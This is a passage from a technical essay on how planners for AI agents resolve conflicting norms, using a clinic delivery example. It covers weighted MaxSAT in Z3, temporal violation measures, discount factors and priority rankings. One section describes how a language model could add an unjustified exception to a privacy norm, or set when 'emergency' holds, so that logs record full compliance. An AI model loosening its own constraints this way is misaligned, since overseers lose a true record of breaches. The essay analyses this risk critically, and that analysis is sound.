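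The second search would be risky in a live guard. In *MANTRA*, the procedure model comes from the manual, so a run that the model allows but a check rejects is some evidence that the check is too strict. The clinic's world model contains only facts and the effects of tools. Plan A fails only N1 and Plan C fails only N2, so the same search would send the privacy norm and the deadline to the judge as candidates for deletion. These failures would show only that each norm rules out some plan, as any norm should.

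In PolicyBank, a developer runs the agent on test tasks before deployment and, when it fails, explains what it should have done. A second language model then adds or revises notes on when the agent may use each tool. On the airline's policy-gap tasks, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 0.01 to 0.74, compared with 0.90 using clarifications written by hand. The rate reached 0.31 when the developer reported only success or failure, so most of the improvement depended on the developer stating the intended behaviour.

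Even with explanations, the system could overcorrect a rule. After one failure, it widened the insurance rule so much that the agent approved an ineligible voluntary cancellation. The mistake showed up in a later task, and the system narrowed the rule to cancellations for unforeseen reasons. Choi and colleagues present this as normal refinement, which it is before deployment, but in a live system the airline would already have paid the refund.

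### Telling a correction from a concession

An unjustified repair relaxes a norm permanently, and no violation is logged. Suppose the solver reports that N1 blocks Plan A, and a language model responds by adding an emergency exception to N1. The agent then sends the same record to the same pharmacy as it would if it had openly dropped N1 for the evening. Dropping N1 would have been logged as a violation, and N1 would have applied again the next day. Instead, the log records full compliance and the exception stays in N1.

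Some edit to the norms will always restore feasibility, so restoring it doesn't show that an edit is right. For any plan that breaks a norm N, replacing N with "either N holds or the agent carries out exactly this plan" makes the plan compliant. The justification for an edit has to come from outside the conflict. The clinic's written policy or a law that binds the clinic might contain the exception, or the person responsible for the norm might confirm that it was always part of the rule. That person should also be willing to make the same edit on an evening when there is no conflict to resolve. If the emergency exception appears only when couriers are expensive, the clinic is trading privacy for money.

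The solver can help by listing what an edit newly permits. The query N1′ ∧ ¬N1, joined to the model of the tools, returns plans that the new formula allows and the old one forbade. Plan A is among them. So is a plan in which the agent sends the record to an insurer a month after the emergency, because a weak-until formula imposes nothing further once its condition has been true. The clinic's manager can see that this is wrong without reading any logic. A closer version of the policy is:

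G(send_record → consent ∨ (emergency ∧ recipient_provides_care))

Someone also has to control which facts the solver treats as true. If the language model decides when "emergency" is true, it can widen the exception without editing a formula. That would be much harder if "emergency" depended on a doctor's entry in the patient's file.

The evidence may also not show which side is wrong. Choi and colleagues built their tests from places where an existing benchmark's expected answers contradicted its written policy, and they treated the answers as the true requirement. They acknowledge that the usual response would be to call the answers labelling errors and correct them to match the policy. In one test, an insured customer cancels because of a "change of plans", and the expected outcome is a refund. Someone could defend the refund as what the airline always meant, or reject it as a concession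 to the customer. Only somebody with authority over the policy can say which reading is right.

At the clinic, that person is the manager. If she says that the privacy policy has no emergency exception and that nobody intended one, then N1 is correct as written, the conflict is real, and every plan available to the agent tonight breaks a norm.

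## What does weighted relaxation do?

When every plan breaks a norm, some breaches may still be worse than others. Weighted relaxation puts the difference into numbers.

### The optimisation problem

The underlying problem is a variant of SAT, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) defines *weighted partial MaxSAT*, the version a planner needs. Each soft clause has a weight, and the best solution satisfies every hard clause and minimizes the total weight of the unsatisfied soft clauses. *MaxSMT* extends this to formulas with arithmetic, which the clinic needs for its spending limit.

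For a plan π, let vᵢ(π) be 1 if π breaks norm Nᵢ and 0 if it keeps it. The solver's task is then:

minimise w₁·v₁(π) + w₂·v₂(π) + … + wₙ·vₙ(π), over all plans π that satisfy the hard constraints

In the clinic, the starting facts and the effects of the tools stay hard, and all four norms become soft. Suppose the clinic gives N1 (the record) a weight of 5, N2 (the deadline) 10, N3 (the spending limit) 3 and N4 (off-duty staff) 3. Plan A breaks only N1, for a penalty of 5. Plan B breaks N3 and N4, for a penalty of 6. Plan C breaks N2, for a penalty of 10. The solver returns Plan A, and the agent sends the patient's record to the outside pharmacy.

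Weighted relaxation selects the plan whose broken norms have the lowest total weight. As long as every weight is positive, those norms form a minimal correction set. If they contained a smaller correction set, some other plan would break only norms in that smaller set, and their total weight would be lower. The weights therefore determine whether the plan breaks {N1}, {N2} or {N3, N4}.

### Entering the norms in a solver

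In Z3's Python interface, a programmer enters a hard constraint with `add` and a soft one with `add_soft`, so the clinic's privacy norm becomes `add_soft(N1, 5)`. The 5 is an optional weight. According to Z3's *Optimize Class Reference*, the penalty for violating a soft constraint is 1 if the programmer supplies no weight. *SMT-LIBv2 Extensions*, the manual for OptiMathSAT, another optimising solver, gives the same default. Z3's `add_soft` also accepts a list of formulas. A programmer can therefore pass it all four norms without deciding how much each one matters, and get a working planner that gives a patient's privacy the same weight as the rule about off-duty staff.

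Duplicate norms can also change which plan the solver chooses. Microsoft's *Soft Constraints*, a page of the Z3 guide, explains that a programmer can enter the same soft constraint more than once and that each repetition counts separately. Policy manuals repeat norms, so a language model could extract the same one twice. If it extracted N1 from both the clinic's privacy chapter and its pharmacy chapter, the penalty for disclosure would be 10 instead of 5, and the solver would choose Plan B, whose penalty is 6.

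Programmers can also tag soft constraints with a name. Z3 adds up the penalties of constraints that share a name and treats each name as a separate objective. By default, it optimises these objectives in order rather than adding them together, so a later one matters only when the earlier ones leave a choice (Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein, 2015, *νZ*). Suppose a programmer gave each of the clinic's norms its own name, to make the output easier to read, and entered them in the order N1 to N4. Z3 would first keep N1, then N2, and so return Plan B, even though Plan A has the lower total penalty.

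### How the choice depends on the numbers

| Weights of N1, N2, N3, N4 | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 3, 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | A |
| 5, 10, 3, 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | B |
| 5, 10, 3, 3, with N1 entered twice | 10 | 6 | 10 | B |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | A or C |

Lowering the weight of N4 from 3 to 1 keeps the record in the clinic. The choice switches at 2, where Plans A and B both have a total penalty of 5. So the patient's privacy depends on how much weight the clinic gives to not phoning a nurse on her evening off, and whoever set that weight may not have been thinking about records at all. N2's weight doesn't affect the choice as long as it stays above 5.

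With equal weights, Plans A and C tie. The solver can return either, depending on its search order, which may change with the order of the formulas or the software version. One plan breaches the patient's privacy and the other leaves the patient without a dose overnight. In both cases the solver reports an optimal plan with a cost of 1, and its report does not show that a very different plan had the same cost.

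A planner can check for ties if its designers include that step. RC2, a MaxSAT solver in the PySAT toolkit, can list solutions in order of the total weight of the constraints they break, and the example in its documentation has three solutions with a total of 2. With Z3, the planner could fix this total at its minimum and search for a plan that breaks a different set of norms. If one exists, the weights don't determine which plan to choose, and the agent needs a tie-breaking rule or a person to decide.

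### How a solver proves that no plan is cheaper

Many MaxSAT solvers use unsatisfiable cores instead of listing every plan and adding up its penalties. Alòs, Ansótegui and Torres (2026) describe the loop of such a *core-guided* algorithm. It checks whether some solution satisfies all the hard and soft constraints. If so, that solution is optimal. If not, the algorithm replaces the soft constraints in the core with new ones, raises its lower bound on the total penalty and checks again.

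The details of the replacement differ between solvers. In example code for Z3, of which Libre-Chip hosts a copy, the algorithm finds the smallest weight in the core and subtracts it from every member. It then adds a new soft constraint with that weight, under which a solution may break at most one member of the core. With the clinic's first set of weights, the run goes like this:

| Step | Left on N1 | Left on N2 | Left on N3 | Left on N4 | Lower bound |
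|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Core {N1, N2, N3} | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Core {N1, N2, N4} | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

1. No plan keeps all four norms, and the solver returns the core {N1, N2, N3}. Every plan breaks at least one of these norms, and the cheapest of them weighs 3, so every plan costs at least 3. The solver subtracts 3 from each and drops N3, which has no weight left.
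2. The next query still has no solution, and the core is {N1, N2, N4}. The smallest remaining weight is N1's 2. The solver subtracts 2 from each, drops N1, and raises the bound to 5.
3. The third query contains N2, N4 and the two new "at most one" constraints. Plan A satisfies all of them, since N1 is the only norm it breaks. Its cost is 5, which equals the bound, so no plan can be cheaper.

The new constraints ensure that a plan that breaks two members of a core is penalized for both. A plan that breaks both N1 and N2 should have a total penalty of 15. After step 2, its total is still 15: the bound of 5, the 5 left on N2, and penalties of 3 and 2 for breaking two members of each core.

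The bound of 5 is easy to check by hand. It splits into 3 for the first core and 2 for the second, and each norm gets the sum of the numbers for the cores it is in. N1 and N2 are in both cores, so each gets 5, while N3 gets 3 and N4 gets 2. None of these totals is greater than the norm's weight. Every plan breaks at least one norm in each core, so the totals of the norms it breaks add up to at least 5, and therefore so do their weights.

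Z3's default algorithm, MaxRes, builds different replacement formulas but uses cores to raise the lower bound in the same way. An agent with a deadline may prefer WMax, another Z3 algorithm, which finds a solution and then looks for ones with lower penalties. Bjørner and colleagues note that a user can interrupt WMax at any point and keep an upper bound. An agent that interrupted it early might have only Plan C, with a penalty of 10, and not know that Plan A existed. If the agent instead interrupted the core-guided search after step 1, it would know that every plan has a penalty of at least 3 but would have no plan. Bjørner and colleagues found MaxRes generally much faster, so an agent would hardly need to consider WMax for a problem as small as the clinic's.

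### When a language model writes the weights

All this assumes that somebody has turned the norms and their importance into formulas and numbers. Orvalho and colleagues tested whether a language model can do this translation. The model reads a problem in ordinary English and writes a Python program that encodes it as weighted partial MaxSAT, which RC2 then solves. In one version, the model first outlines the encoding's variables, hard constraints and preferences. If the program crashes or produces output in the wrong format, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five times.

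The problems came from three families:

- **Independent set:** choose as many points of a network as possible so that no two are connected.
- **Scheduling:** give each job a start time, subject to rules about order and to preferred deadlines.
- **Set cover:** choose sets that together contain every required element, at the lowest cost.

Each family had 25 problems in four variants, one without user preferences and three with them, for a total of 300. Orvalho and colleagues accepted an answer only if it satisfied all the hard constraints and was as good as the optimum of a reference encoding that the model never saw. The table shows the share of accepted answers when the model answered directly and when it drafted a plan and used the solver.

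| Model | Independent set | Scheduling | Set cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% → 56% | 0% → 59% | 34% → 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 51% | 0% → 56% | 29% → 82% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0% → 24% | 0% → 8% | 14% → 45% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 0% → 20% | 0% → 4% | 17% → 29% |

The average rate across all models and problems rose from 7.8% to 43.4%, according to a workshop version of the work, *Solving MaxSAT Problems from Natural Language Descriptions with LLMs and PySAT* (2026). The rate was only 11.8% when the models were asked to reason step by step, and 18.2% when they could write ordinary programs without a solver. The drafting step helped the two stronger models and often hurt the weaker ones. Qwen3-Coder solved 22% of the scheduling problems without a draft and 4% with one.

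Results are much worse on the variants with preferences, which matter most for a planner with weighted norms. GPT-5.5, with a draft and the solver, solved 96% of the independent-set problems without preferences, but 72%, 28% and 8% in the three variants with them. In scheduling, it solved 92% without preferences, and 92%, 20% and 20% in the three variants with them. Each figure comes from only 25 problems, and a rejected answer may have broken a hard constraint or may only have been suboptimal. Still, the best models often failed to turn stated preferences into an encoding with the right optimum, even though the solver did all the optimising.

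In the paper's worked example, the model that writes the program has to choose the weights. Six jobs have to run one at a time, and the task is to minimise the total weight of missed deadlines. The description labels three deadlines "high" priority and three "medium", but gives no numerical weights. The choice of weights makes no difference in this example. Job J1 should start at time 0, but two other jobs have to run before it, so every schedule misses J1's deadline. The schedule that GPT-5.5 and the solver produced misses no other deadline, so it is optimal under any positive weights.

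The same task includes a rule for breaking ties, which is to take the lexicographically earliest of equally good schedules. The published schedule breaks this rule by starting J0 at time 4, although a schedule with the same penalty starts J5 at 0 and J0 at 1. The scoring accepted any schedule with the lowest penalty, so this did not count as an error. In the clinic case, a tie-breaking rule that was written in the English text but not encoded for the solver would not prevent the solver from choosing arbitrarily between privacy and medicine.

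In the clinic, the translation of words into numbers would also decide the outcome. Suppose the manager calls privacy and the deadline "high priority", and spending and off-duty calls "medium priority":

| High | Medium | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | A or C |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | all three |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |

All three translations are faithful to the manager's words. A language model could choose any of them, and the solver would then prove its answer optimal.

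### The case for weights

If every norm were hard, the agent would have no plan for tonight and would end up by default with Plan C, the worst one under the clinic's weights. With soft norms, the solver returns a plan whenever the hard facts are consistent and the search has time to finish.

The result is also reproducible, unlike a language model's judgement. If the clinic asked a model to "use good sense", the model might favour privacy on Monday and the deadline on Tuesday, and nobody could say why. A weight of 5 is in a file where the manager can read it, compare it with the others and change it. She can test the planner on invented evenings before the agent deals with patients, and she can calculate that Plan A is no longer chosen once N4's weight falls below 2. The argument that the chosen plan is optimal is short enough to check by hand.

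Choosing between the plans without numerical weights still involves a trade-off. Anyone who chooses Plan A over Plan B has decided that, tonight, disclosing the record is less bad than spending 320 euros and calling a nurse at home. With weights, somebody has to make such comparisons in advance, and the same comparison applies to every patient.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows that no available plan violates norms with a total weight below 5 when the weights are 5, 10, 3 and 3. An equally good proof shows that Plan B is optimal when they are 5, 10, 3 and 1. Neither proof is a reason to prefer one set of weights to the other. The workshop paper makes a similar point, that "solver optimality and semantic correctness are distinct", meaning that the solver optimises whatever formula it receives. Orvalho and colleagues could compare each answer with a reference encoding, but the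 clinic has no reference that contains the correct weight for disclosing a record. Whether people can supply one is a separate difficulty.

Stating a weight explicitly doesn't make its implications obvious. A manager who enters 5 for privacy and 3 each for spending and off-duty calls may mean only that privacy matters more than either. Weights of 7, 3 and 3 would express the same opinion, but Plan B would then have won with the lower total, 6 against 7. The weights also determine how privacy compares with the other two norms combined, which she may never have considered.

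Adding up weights creates this problem, which gets worse as the number of norms grows. In *Solving (Weighted) Partial MaxSAT through Satisfiability Testing*, a soft clause with weight w is equivalent to w copies of the clause, and a solution is scored by the total weight of the clauses it falsifies. Enough light clauses can therefore outweigh any heavy one. Suppose the clinic adds a courtesy norm with a weight of 1 against phoning a patient after 19:00, and the planner creates one such formula for each patient. One evening, the agent can avoid disclosing a record only by rearranging the courier's round, which means phoning six patients late. The calls have a total weight of 6 and the disclosure has a weight of 5, so the solver discloses the record, although few people would think that slightly annoying six patients is a good enough reason to do so.

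Raising N1's weight to 100 only moves the limit to a hundred late calls. If the clinic knows how many soft formulas there will be, it can space the weights so widely that all the lighter norms together never outweigh a heavier one. The weights then work as a ranking, and Z3 solves weights such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 in order of rank, according to Microsoft's *Advanced Topics*. But a planner that creates a soft formula for each patient can exceed any number the clinic expected.

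The clinic could also make N1 hard, which is equivalent to giving it infinite weight. No number of late calls could then justify disclosure, and tonight the solver would return Plan B. But on an evening when the nurse cannot be reached and waiting is impossible, a hard N1 could leave the solver with no plan, and avoiding that was part of the appeal of weights. A planner that always returns a plan must give a finite weight to every norm that a plan might need to break, including norms the clinic would have preferred to keep hard.

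The sum also doesn't depend on how badly a plan breaks a norm. Breaking N3 adds 3 to the total whether the courier charges 320 euros or 32,000, and breaking N2 adds 10 whether the medicine arrives at 20:01 or the next morning.

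## How is a violation measured when norms extend over time?

Suppose the clinic also has a driver on duty tonight who can bring the medicine at 20:10 (Plan D). Plans C and D both break only the deadline, N2, although Plan C leaves the patient waiting until 08:00. With a weight of 10 on N2, both plans get a penalty of 10. The solver still chooses Plan A, which has a penalty of 5, so the agent would disclose a medical record to get the medicine there ten minutes sooner than Plan D would.

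If a planner only checks whether a whole plan satisfies each formula, an agent that has broken a norm has no reason to stop breaking it. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) plans for robots this way. It gives each formula a reward and searches for the run whose satisfied formulas have the highest total reward. *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (Rahmani and O'Kane, 2020) adds a hard formula that every run must satisfy. Its example is a robot that juggles and makes balloon animals in the two common rooms of a retirement home. If the residents of one room would rather not see balloon animals, the first one made there breaks that norm, and making a thousand more there does not lower the plan's score.

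A count suits some norms. Both papers deal with runs that never end, and with goals such as visiting each room again and again forever. A robot either meets such a goal or doesn't, and there is no obvious amount by which it falls short, as there is when it misses a deadline.

### Counts, durations, magnitudes and running costs

There are three common alternatives to a count. Duration is how long a plan breaks a norm. Magnitude is how far a quantity goes past its limit. A summed penalty adds an amount for each time step in which the plan breaks the norm. The table shows all four measures for the clinic's deadline and spending limit, with ten-minute steps and a penalty of 1 per step.

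| Measure | 10 minutes late | 12 hours late | 320 euros, unapproved | 32,000 euros, unapproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration | 10 minutes | 720 minutes | until the run ends | until the run ends |
| Magnitude | 10 minutes | 720 minutes | 120 euros | 31,800 euros |
| Summed cost | 1 | 72 | 1 per step until the run ends | 1 per step until the run ends |

Duration is a good measure of lateness, though it treats every minute as equally bad. Twelve patients who each wait an hour count the same as one who waits twelve hours, though for many medicines the single long wait is worse. Duration is a poor measure of quick acts with lasting effects. Sending a record takes a second, so a planner that multiplied N1's weight by the time spent sending would assign disclosure almost no penalty.

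How long a violation lasts also depends on how the formula is worded. The clinic's first version of N1, ¬record_sent W consent, uses a fact that stays true after the record is sent. If the agent sends the record at 18:00 and the run ends at 19:30, the plan breaks this formula for an hour and a half. The version that uses the action send_record is broken only at the moment of sending. A planner that measures violation time would treat the two versions differently, while one that counts broken formulas would treat them alike.

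*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure that handles both kinds of breach by adding the time spent in forbidden states to the number of forbidden transitions. Somebody has to choose the weights that determine how many minutes of lateness are as bad as one disclosure.

Of the four measures, only magnitude separates a courier who charges 320 euros from one who charges 32,000. Some temporal logics come with a *robustness* score, which is negative when a plan breaks a rule and positive when it keeps the rule with room to spare. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues warn that a system can then use a wide margin on one rule to offset a small breach of another. Their example is a car that drives off the road to get as far as possible from other vehicles. In the clinic, a plan that spent nothing could use the unspent 200 euros to offset a late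 delivery. Counting only the excess over a limit, as in the table, prevents this, but euros must still be compared with minutes.

A summed penalty depends on how finely the model divides time. With five-minute steps, the twelve-hour delay would incur a penalty of 144 instead of 72, while the penalty for sending the record once would not change. A programmer who shortened the steps to make the model more accurate, but left the individual penalties unchanged, would double the importance of punctuality relative to privacy.

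Another approach is to have people name the acceptable fallbacks. Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, use a connective that means "this if possible, otherwise that". The clinic could ask for delivery by 20:00, otherwise by 21:00, otherwise by morning. Their formula gives these outcomes dissatisfaction scores of 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, and no delivery scores 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the planner minimises the expected score. Guaranteed delivery at 21:00 ties with a coin toss between on time and the next morning, since both have an expected score of 1/2. The manager who wrote the list only ranked three outcomes, and may not have meant to treat these two options as equal.

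### Letting a norm skip a step

The usual way to build a measure of time into a planner comes from work on robots and driverless cars. Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, measure a violation by the smallest number of states one would have to erase from a trace for the rest to satisfy the rule. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, weight each erased state by how long it lasts. They consider a car that must reach its destination when something blocks the right-hand lane. The car has to leave the lane but should spend as little time as possible outside it.

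The clinic has to rewrite its deadline before it can use this method. N2 requires that at some moment, no later than 20:00, the medicine has arrived. If a trace contains no such moment, erasing states will not create one. The method is meant for norms that forbid something, so the deadline becomes:

G(time > 20:00 → delivered)

Delivery becomes the goal that every plan must reach. Otherwise, an agent could satisfy the new formula by ending its run at 19:59.

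The planner then proceeds as follows:

1. Turn each norm into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace one state at a time and accepts it only if the trace satisfies the norm. The automaton for the deadline starts in a state called "fine so far". It stays there while the time is 20:00 or earlier, or once the medicine has arrived. Anything else moves it to a state called "broken", from which there is no way back.
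2. Add transitions that let the automaton skip a forbidden step at a price. In the simplest version, the automaton stays where it is, as if somebody had erased that step from the trace. The automaton can now accept every trace, and the cheapest way to accept one costs exactly as much as the trace's violation.
3. Combine the automata of all the norms. A state of the combined automaton lists the current state of each one, and the price of a step is the sum of their prices.
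4. Combine the result with the model of the world. Each state of this *product* pairs a situation, such as "20:00, medicine in the car", with a state of the combined automaton. Two states are connected only if some action leads from the first situation to the second, so the facts and the effects of the tools stay hard.
5. Search the product for the cheapest path from the start to the goal. This is an ordinary shortest-path problem, like finding the quickest route on a map.

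Suppose the clinic sets a penalty of 1 for each ten-minute step of lateness, and one-time penalties of 5 for sending the record, 3 for the unapproved payment and 3 for the off-duty call. The total penalty is now 1 for Plan D, 5 for Plan A, 6 for Plan B and 72 for Plan C. The search returns Plan D, which keeps the record in the clinic.

If a compliant plan existed, its violation would be 0, so the same search would find it. Reyes Castro and colleagues' planner then chooses the fastest of the plans tied for the lowest violation. It does not need to establish that the norms conflict before relaxing them. This is convenient, but nothing in the procedure forces a pause between finding a conflict and choosing which norm to break.

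Later work in this line by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues organises the rules into a *prioritized safety specification*, which assigns each rule a weight and a level. The weights affect only comparisons within a level. In their driving example, avoiding collisions is alone at the top level and staying on the road is alone at the second. Keeping clear of other vehicles and staying in the correct lane share the third level, where the planner adds up the two violations.

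### A vacuum robot that suspends its norms

So far, the planner has known exactly what each action will do. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) extends the method to worlds where an action's outcome can depend on chance. One existing approach for such worlds chooses the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that is most likely to satisfy all the norms. When the norms conflict, that probability is zero for every policy, so the approach cannot choose between them.

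Their agent therefore makes an extra choice at each step. Besides picking an action, it decides for each norm whether to keep it or suspend it. A suspended norm's automaton stays in its current state, and the agent pays the norm's weight w. The total is:

violation cost = Σ γᵗ · (weights of the norms suspended at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ is below 1 (0.99 in the experiments), so a violation counts slightly less the later it happens. The runs never end, so without discounting, a policy that suspended even one norm forever would have an infinite cost, and the planner could not compare two such policies. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost.

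After each step, the agent also recalculates which earlier steps to count as suspended, to minimize the measured violation given what has happened since. A log written at the time could therefore list different suspensions from those the agent later uses to plan.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the method in a simulation with a vacuum-cleaning robot, two rooms and one person. The robot has up to four norms:

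| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

In the first of four scenarios, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it cannot fully satisfy because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot works for as long as it can and then recharges. If the battery went flat, the robot would have to suspend the norm forever, for a total violation of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

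In the second scenario, the robot also has the norm against damage, and it finds a puddle that would harm it but will evaporate within three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while the penalty for vacuuming the puddle is 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, the robot cleans it.

The robot then encounters broken glass. Vacuuming the glass damages the robot, but leaving it there injures the person each time they enter the room. The robot cannot warn anyone. The person changes rooms with a probability of 0.125 at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming it is only 200, so the robot vacuums it despite the damage.

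In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. A warning lets the person enter the room safely, and then the robot can leave the glass on the floor forever. It takes one step to reach the person, and there is a probability of 0.8 that the call is still going on by then. The expected cost of this plan is:

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

That is below the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call, warns the person and leaves the glass where it is.

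In each case, the robot broke the norms that it should have broken given the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the behaviour reasonable, and most people would probably agree about the puddle and the first broken glass. The simulation does not test whether people would choose these weights, or whether they would want glass left on the floor indefinitely to spare a vacuum cleaner. The planner also needs the exact probabilities of everything that can happen, which Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge an agent rarely has.

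### The discount factor can decide which norm gives way

Interrupting the call accounts for only 3.96 of the 103.96. The other 100 comes from the floor staying dirty forever, and it is that large almost entirely because of the discount factor. The norm's weight is 1, and dividing it by 1 − 0.99 multiplies it by 100.

Kasenberg and Scheutz report the result only for 0.99. I calculated the other rows in this table using their formula and weights.

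| Discount factor | Warn and leave the glass | Vacuum the glass | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 53.92 | 200 | warn |
| 0.99 (in the paper) | 103.96 | 200 | warn |
| 0.995 | 203.98 | 200 | vacuum |
| 0.999 | 1,004.00 | 200 | vacuum |

Raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.995 increases the penalty for warning the person and leaving the glass to about 204. The robot would then vacuum the glass and damage itself instead. Adding 1 to the vacuuming plan's penalty for the step in which the glass is still on the floor would not change this. The robot's choice switches at a factor of about 0.9949. The four weights, the probabilities, the rooms and the person are the same in every row.

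The robot's norms give damage a weight of 200 and a dirty room a weight of 1, so a manager reviewing them might reasonably conclude that the robot would tolerate some dirt to avoid damage. How much dirt depends on the discount factor γ, which was included to keep the sums finite but also determines how a small permanent violation compares with a large brief one. At γ = 0.99, a room that stays dirty forever counts half as much as one damaging step, and at 0.995 the two count equally.

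Discounting also favors plans that delay a violation. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, damage that carries a penalty of 200 now carries a penalty of about 121 if it happens fifty steps later. This is hard to defend for some norms, since an injury next week is no better than an injury today.

Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the validity of discounting future wrongs is debatable, and they consider two replacements. One is to plan for a fixed number of steps and ignore everything after that, which they say would be similarly short-sighted. On the same figures, with no discounting, leaving the glass would count as 4 plus 1 for every step in the plan. The robot's choice would then depend on the number of steps, as it did on γ. A robot that planned 100 steps ahead would warn the person, and one that planned 300 steps ahead would vacuum.

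The other replacement is the average cost per step over an endless run. It removes the dependence on a horizon, but any temporary violation then averages out to zero. The robot would vacuum the glass, since a one-time cost of 200 disappears in the average and the cost of a permanently dirty room does not. It would also have no reason to avoid a single injury, because a one-time cost of 40,000 disappears too. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that some hybrid may work and leave it to future research.

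An agent whose job has a definite end, like the clinic's, doesn't need discounting, because its run ends when the medicine arrives. It still needs a rule for effects that outlast the run, such as a disclosed record, which stays disclosed after the delivery. Whether the planner penalizes the disclosure once or for every hour until the run ends depends, again, on how someone wrote the formula and set the penalty.

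### The cost of adding norms

According to Kasenberg and Scheutz, the time and memory the method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, and it soon becomes impractical even for moderately sized sets. Each norm doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations for every action. The vacuum robot's four norms give 16 combinations, and the 24 formulas of Soteria's smallest test policy would give about 16.8 million. Each norm's automaton also multiplies the number of states in the product. Kasenberg and Scheutz propose heuristics to pick out the norms relevant to a situation, but did not build any.

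Counting whole formulas can also require exponential computation. A planner could test every subset of the norms separately, which takes up to 2ⁿ runs of a model checker for n norms. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* replaces these runs with a single search, but the product it searches can still grow exponentially with the total length of the formulas. However, individual formulas are usually short, and their automata are often much smaller than the worst case.

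For simpler norms, a planner can avoid building the product. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a method from 2021 that accepts only rules of the form "always P", where P refers only to the current state and the next one, and where repeating a state in the trace makes no difference. A planner can tell whether a step breaks such a rule by looking at the two states the step connects, so it can attach the penalties directly to the steps in the world model and needs no automata. The graph stays the same size however many rules there are, and standard route-finding algorithms such as Dijkstra's can search it. Despite the restriction, rules of this form were enough to express everything that the organisers enforced in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 contest for driverless cars.

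All four of the clinic's norms fit this form once the deadline has been rewritten and the world model records whether the patient has consented. The fallback norm N5 does not fit, because it requires a phone call at some point after a missed deadline, and no pair of neighbouring states shows whether that call will ever come. The 2021 method also assumes that each action has one known result. To allow for a courier who might not turn up, the clinic would need something closer to the vacuum robot's method, with its larger product and its list of probabilities.

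## What changes if norms are ranked instead of weighed?

With weights, six slightly late phone calls could outweigh the disclosure of a medical record. A strict priority ordering prevents this, because no gain on lower norms can make up for a loss on a higher one. It is also called a *lexicographic* ordering because it works the way a dictionary sorts words, where the first letter that differs decides the order regardless of the letters after it.

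### One norm at a time

A planner can apply a ranking with the *preemptive* method. It minimises the violation of the top norm while ignoring the others, adds the result as a hard constraint, and moves on to the next norm. Suppose the driver of Plan D is off sick, so only Plans A, B and C remain. The clinic ranks the deadline first, then the record, the spending limit and off-duty staff (N2, N1, N3, N4):

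1. Plans A and B keep N2. The planner makes N2 a hard constraint, which eliminates Plan C.
2. Of the two plans left, only Plan B keeps N1. The planner makes N1 hard too, which eliminates Plan A.
3. Plan B breaks N3 and N4, but no other plan is left, so the planner accepts both violations.

The agent pays the courier 320 euros and calls the nurse at home. If the clinic moves N3 above N1, step 2 eliminates Plan B instead, and the agent sends the record to the outside pharmacy.

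Four norms have 24 possible orders. Ten select Plan A, ten select Plan C, and four select Plan B. The four that select Plan B are those that rank both N1 and N2 above N3 and N4, so the clinic can get Plan B without deciding whether privacy matters more than the deadline.

Ranking helps with the manager's "high" and "medium" labels, which led to three different results when converted to weights. If the planner treats the labels as strict levels, it first minimises the number of high-priority norms (N1 and N2) that a plan breaks. Plan B breaks none and the other two plans break one each, so the planner chooses Plan B without needing numerical weights.

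A full ranking also removes the tie between Plans A and C that equal weights produced. When violations are yes-or-no, two plans tie only if they break exactly the same norms.

### Weights that reproduce a ranking

For yes-or-no violations, widely spaced weights can do the same job, such as 8, 4, 2 and 1 in order of rank.

| Order | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2, N1, N3, N4 | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 8 | B |
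| N2, N3, N1, N4 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8 | A |

This always works because the highest-ranked norm that only one of two plans breaks outweighs all the norms below it combined. If that norm has a weight of 8, breaking it adds 8 to one plan's total penalty, while the lower norms can add at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 more to the other's. The plan that ranks higher therefore always has the lower total. With 41 norms, as in Soteria's largest test policy, the top weight would be about 1.1 trillion.

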